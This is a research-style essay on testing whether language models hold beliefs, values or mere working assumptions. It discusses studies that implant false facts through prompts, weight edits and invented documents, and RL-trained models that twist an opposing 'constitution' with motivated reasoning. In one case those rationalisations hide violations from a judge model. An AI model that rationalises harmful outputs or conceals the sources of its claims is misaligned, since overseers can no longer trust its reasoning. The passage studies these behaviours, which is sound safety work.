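Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues offer a definition that avoids questions about what happens inside a system by replacing the mental notion of belief with a behavioural notion of acceptance, as Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule explain in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026). An agent accepts a claim if it acts as though it is certain that the claim is true. The test for belief is whether the agent acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim is false. If it would act the same way in either case, its behaviour doesn't reveal what it believes.

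*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies this to a simple game, which we can describe as a war between two armies. The first army is strong with probability 0.9 and knows whether it is. It either defends its position or retreats. The second army sees which it does and decides whether to attack, scoring 1 if it attacks a weak army or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The first army does best by always defending, to look strong, and the second does best by attacking only if the first retreats.

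Suppose the first army is weak but defends. The second army leaves it alone, as it would if it had observed that the first was strong. If the second had observed that the first was weak, it would have attacked. So by the definition, the second army falsely believes that the first is strong.

But weak and strong armies both defend, so the second army learns nothing from seeing the first army defend. Its credence that the first army is strong should still be 0.9, and it acts as though it were certain only because 0.9 is high enough. Now suppose attacking a weak army scores 10 instead of 1. If the first army defends as before, attacking scores 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average and holding back scores 0.9, so the second army should attack. By the definition, it now believes that the first army is weak, although its credence hasn't changed.

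The definition therefore can't distinguish a belief from a working assumption if we apply it to one decision at a time. When the builder drops the third storey, she acts as though she had observed that the house will cost 110 thousand, and she would have kept the storey if she had observed that it would cost less. To see that she doesn't believe the house will cost that much, we have to look at her other decisions, such as refusing her brother's bet.

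Researchers can test whether a model separates what it assumes for planning from what it believes. They can tell it to plan a delivery on the assumption that a road is closed, and it should choose another route. If they then ask how likely it is that the road is open, it should answer from the traffic reports. If it instead repeats that the road is closed, it has either come to believe the assumption or failed to distinguish the new question from the planning task.

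Values are harder to test in this way. An army can observe that another army is weak, but it is unclear what would count as observing that deceiving users is wrong. We could tell the chatbot on good authority that deceiving users is fine and see whether it starts to deceive them. If it doesn't, it may firmly believe that the authority is mistaken, or it may have an aversion to deceiving that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

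### Reflexes and roles

Some apparent values may be simpler than any of these attitudes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may just have learned that whining opens the door, without trying to make its owner believe anything. Similarly, developers train most language models to refuse certain requests, but some models reason about the request while others react to a cue in it.

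Smith and colleagues recommend changing the details of a case to find out which explanation is right. A chatbot that has only learned to avoid false sentences might still mislead a customer with carefully chosen true ones. If the chatbot avoids both, even in situations unlike those in its training, it more plausibly has something like a value against deceiving people.

To test for role-play, Smith and colleagues looked at prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. One casts the model as a secret service agent who knows of a security incident at a secure site and has to answer the President's questions about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were safe, but it also described its own posture and expression, as if it were writing a novel. When it was told after prompts like these that it could stop roleplaying, and was asked about itself, it almost always identified itself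 as Gemini.

A prompt stating that Gemini was Qwen, another company's model, had a more lasting effect. Gemini usually kept calling itself Qwen unless the researchers gave it convincing evidence or used prompts designed to get around its training. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect, so Smith and colleagues doubt that it was just following instructions. They think the original prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself.

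The follow-up message telling a model to stop roleplaying is a useful test, but it also suggests to the model that it was roleplaying. Smith and colleagues also point out that a model might believe a story until someone prompts it to consider whether the story is true. The test is least informative about a chatbot's ordinary honesty. When Gemini stops playing a secret agent, it goes back to being the honest and helpful assistant that its developers trained, but it is much less clear what it would go back to if it stopped playing the assistant.

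### How far an implanted fact spreads

Researchers can measure inferential role more directly with factual claims, because they can put a false claim into a model and see what else changes. *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* (Slocum, Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, including the claim that people normally bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. The researchers tried stating the claim in a prompt, editing the model's weights directly, and training the model further on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true.

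They then set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For the baking temperature, they asked for code for a smart oven and for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompts and invented documents both changed the models' answers, but direct editing mostly didn't. A false law of gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

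Claims given in a prompt behaved more like the builder's figure of 110 thousand than like beliefs, although this test alone would suggest that they had the role of beliefs. Prompted models often abandoned the claim when the researchers told them to answer from common sense and first principles, or when a second model argued against it, whereas models trained on the documents mostly kept it.

Even claims instilled through training didn't always function like beliefs. A model trained on a false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when researchers asked for a critique of a text that stated it. The claims that most obviously contradicted basic knowledge were generally the least stable.

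Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to identify from a model's internal activity whether it is processing a true statement. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, including those implanted by prompting. Stricter probes, designed to find any consistent difference from real knowledge, detected most of the implanted claims and missed only the most plausible ones that models had learned from documents. Such a difference needn't mean that the model disbelieves the claim. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and a probe might be detecting that.

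Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to treat any claim inside a special tag in its prompt as something it already knew. They counted an answer as a success only if it relied on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. In one comparison, the original model, Qwen3-8B, relied on false claims in 30 per cent of its answers, but only 8 per cent of its answers did so without citing the prompt.

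When the original model cited the prompt, it showed that its conclusion rested on a premise someone had supplied, which is much of what containment requires. Sutradhar and Roger's training made the model cite the prompt less. On simple questions about claims that had not appeared in training, the success rate rose from 9 per cent to 65 per cent after training on a hundred other claims, and to 86 per cent after ten thousand. The model still gave up claims under pressure more readily than models trained on documents about a single claim.

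Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for relying on a claim without mentioning the tag. This raised the success rate on several tests, but they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention its source. So they used a tool that translates activity in the model's middle layers into words. When the original model processed a false claim, words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared often. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true claims. This is better evidence of belief than behaviour alone, but someone absorbed in a novel may also not be thinking "false", even though they don't believe the story.

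Slocum and colleagues did not test values. Testing values with their method would require some changes, because most of what follows from "deceiving users is wrong" is about what to do. The care-home manager's hardest case suggests a better test. Researchers could train two copies of a model to take opposite views on whether to risk a driver's life for two residents. They could then tell both, on good authority, that the man at the depot always does the right thing, and ask whether he sent the bus. If the copies gave different answers, and kept to them when betting, their values would be serving as premises for factual conclusions. That result would leave open whether the conclusions were reasonable, which is what Dorr asked about Edgar.

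### When training and instructions conflict

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied how a model reasons when its instructions conflict with its training. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model, with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. In one experiment they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. In the others they rewarded it for always recommending the same kind of option when the choice was between a safe option and a gamble, or between a reward now and a larger one later. Each training set contained fewer than 240 questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the researchers trained it towards the best answer and away from the worst. They went through each set ten times.

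Howe and Carroll then tested the models on about 60 new questions per experiment, with a "constitution" in the prompt that told them to do the opposite of what they had been trained to do. For example, a model trained to recommend immediate rewards was told to favour long-term benefits. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering. As training went on, they followed the constitution less often and increasingly twisted its principles to justify their answers. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning towards a conclusion the reasoner already favours.

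The researchers used a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to grade the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them also graded fifty examples. The two grades matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46.

Some of the justifications relied on convenient predictions. A model that should have chosen the larger, later reward dismissed it with "I may not even need it in a year". Another reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and lead to change. These look like wishful thinking, since the models seem to have made the predictions only to support their choices. But Howe and Carroll measured how the models justified their choices, not what they would have predicted if asked separately. If the first model would have given the same probability of needing the reward before and after training, its remark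 was an excuse and not a change in what it believed.

The set-up may also have encouraged the model to make excuses. Training rewarded only the final answer and correct formatting, and the test prompt required the model to discuss each principle in turn. In the experiments about choices, the prompt asked the model which answer it thought was correct before it discussed the principles. Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes its whole response in a single pass and can see the constitution from the start. When they simply told it to follow the constitution, it complied more often, but its compliance still usually fell during training, though less smoothly.

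The excuses could mislead another model. Howe and Carroll had the original Llama model judge whether each answer followed the constitution. In a growing number of cases, it spotted the violation when it saw only the answer but missed it when it also read the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made this mistake in at most two of sixty cases. So motivated reasoning can distort a reader's judgment even if the model that wrote it has no beliefs.

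Howe and Carroll trained only one small model and ran each experiment once. They also doubt that a leading developer would train a model on data that conflicted entirely with its later instructions. A mixture with a few bad examples might have a much weaker effect.

### Firm values and open questions of fact

Developers who write down the values they want a model to have must decide how firmly it should hold them. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to help her lie to her father about his diagnosis, because she thinks the truth would make him stop eating. A chatbot firmly committed to honesty may refuse even though it can't answer her argument. It can still admit that the lie would probably keep him eating. It would be reasoning wishfully if it said, without evidence, that the truth would improve his appetite. It would then have removed a conflict by changing its view of the facts, like the student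 who decided she could pass her exam without studying.

Training a model to be firm about everything would make this mistake more likely. Slocum and colleagues took it as a sign of deep belief if a model still held an implanted claim after a debate. Their models often tried to convince the other side, citing details from the invented documents. A developer may want a commitment to honesty to survive clever arguments, but a belief about baking temperatures should change in response to good ones. Developers could therefore write a rule that the model should keep its conduct fixed and revise its factual estimates to fit the evidence.

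A cognitivist might object that if a chatbot believes deceiving users is wrong, good arguments ought to weaken that belief. Its developer can agree and still ask the chatbot to keep following the rule against deception. People sometimes keep a promise even after they come to doubt that they should have made it. But a commitment that stays the same whatever the chatbot concludes about right and wrong is more like an intention than a moral belief.

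### Changing the value and keeping the evidence

Separation suggests a more direct test for wishful thinking. Researchers could give several copies of a model the same evidence, tell them to adopt different values, and ask for a forecast that shouldn't depend on those values. Suppose a town is thinking of banning cars from its centre, and shops lost trade in 40 of 100 similar towns that did so. The researchers tell one copy to care most about clean air and another to care most about small businesses, and give a third no such instruction. Each copy estimates the probability that the town's shops will lose trade and says whether the ban is a good idea.

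With no other evidence, all three should give a probability of about 0.4, though they may disagree about the ban. If the clean-air copy gives 0.25, its value has affected its forecast. Suppose the copy values cleaner air at 1 and a loss of trade at −3. At 0.4, the ban has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so the copy should oppose it. At 0.25, the expected value is +0.25, so the copy would recommend the ban even though, given the evidence, the ban is a net loss by its own values.

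A different forecast alone would not show wishful thinking, because the copy might only be predicting what an environmentalist would say. To check, the researchers could tell the copy to drop the role and then repeat the question, as Smith and colleagues did. They could also ask for estimates that depend on the forecast, such as next year's tax revenue from the shops.

| What the copies do | Likely explanation |
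|---|---|
| They disagree about the ban, but all forecast about 0.4 | The values affect only what they recommend |
| Their forecasts differ, but return to about 0.4 when they drop the role | They were playing a part |
| Their forecasts differ, affect the tax estimates and survive the request to drop the role | The values have changed something that works like a belief |

The researchers would have to repeat the test with different wordings, in case one instruction drew attention to the 60 towns where shops did not lose trade. They should also avoid questions where a value can legitimately affect the forecast. For example, a copy instructed to be honest has good reason to predict that it will mention the 40 towns, because it is predicting its own conduct. If the evidence included a reliable statement that the mayor always does the right thing, copies with different values might also reasonably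 disagree about what she will do.

Values instilled by training might have different effects from values given in a prompt, as was the case with implanted facts. Researchers could start with Howe and Carroll's models, taking one trained to recommend gambles and another trained to recommend safe options. They could show both models the same record of how a gamble has turned out, then ask how likely it is to pay off next time and whether to take it. If the two models gave the same probability but opposite recommendations, their training would have changed what they favour without changing their forecasts.
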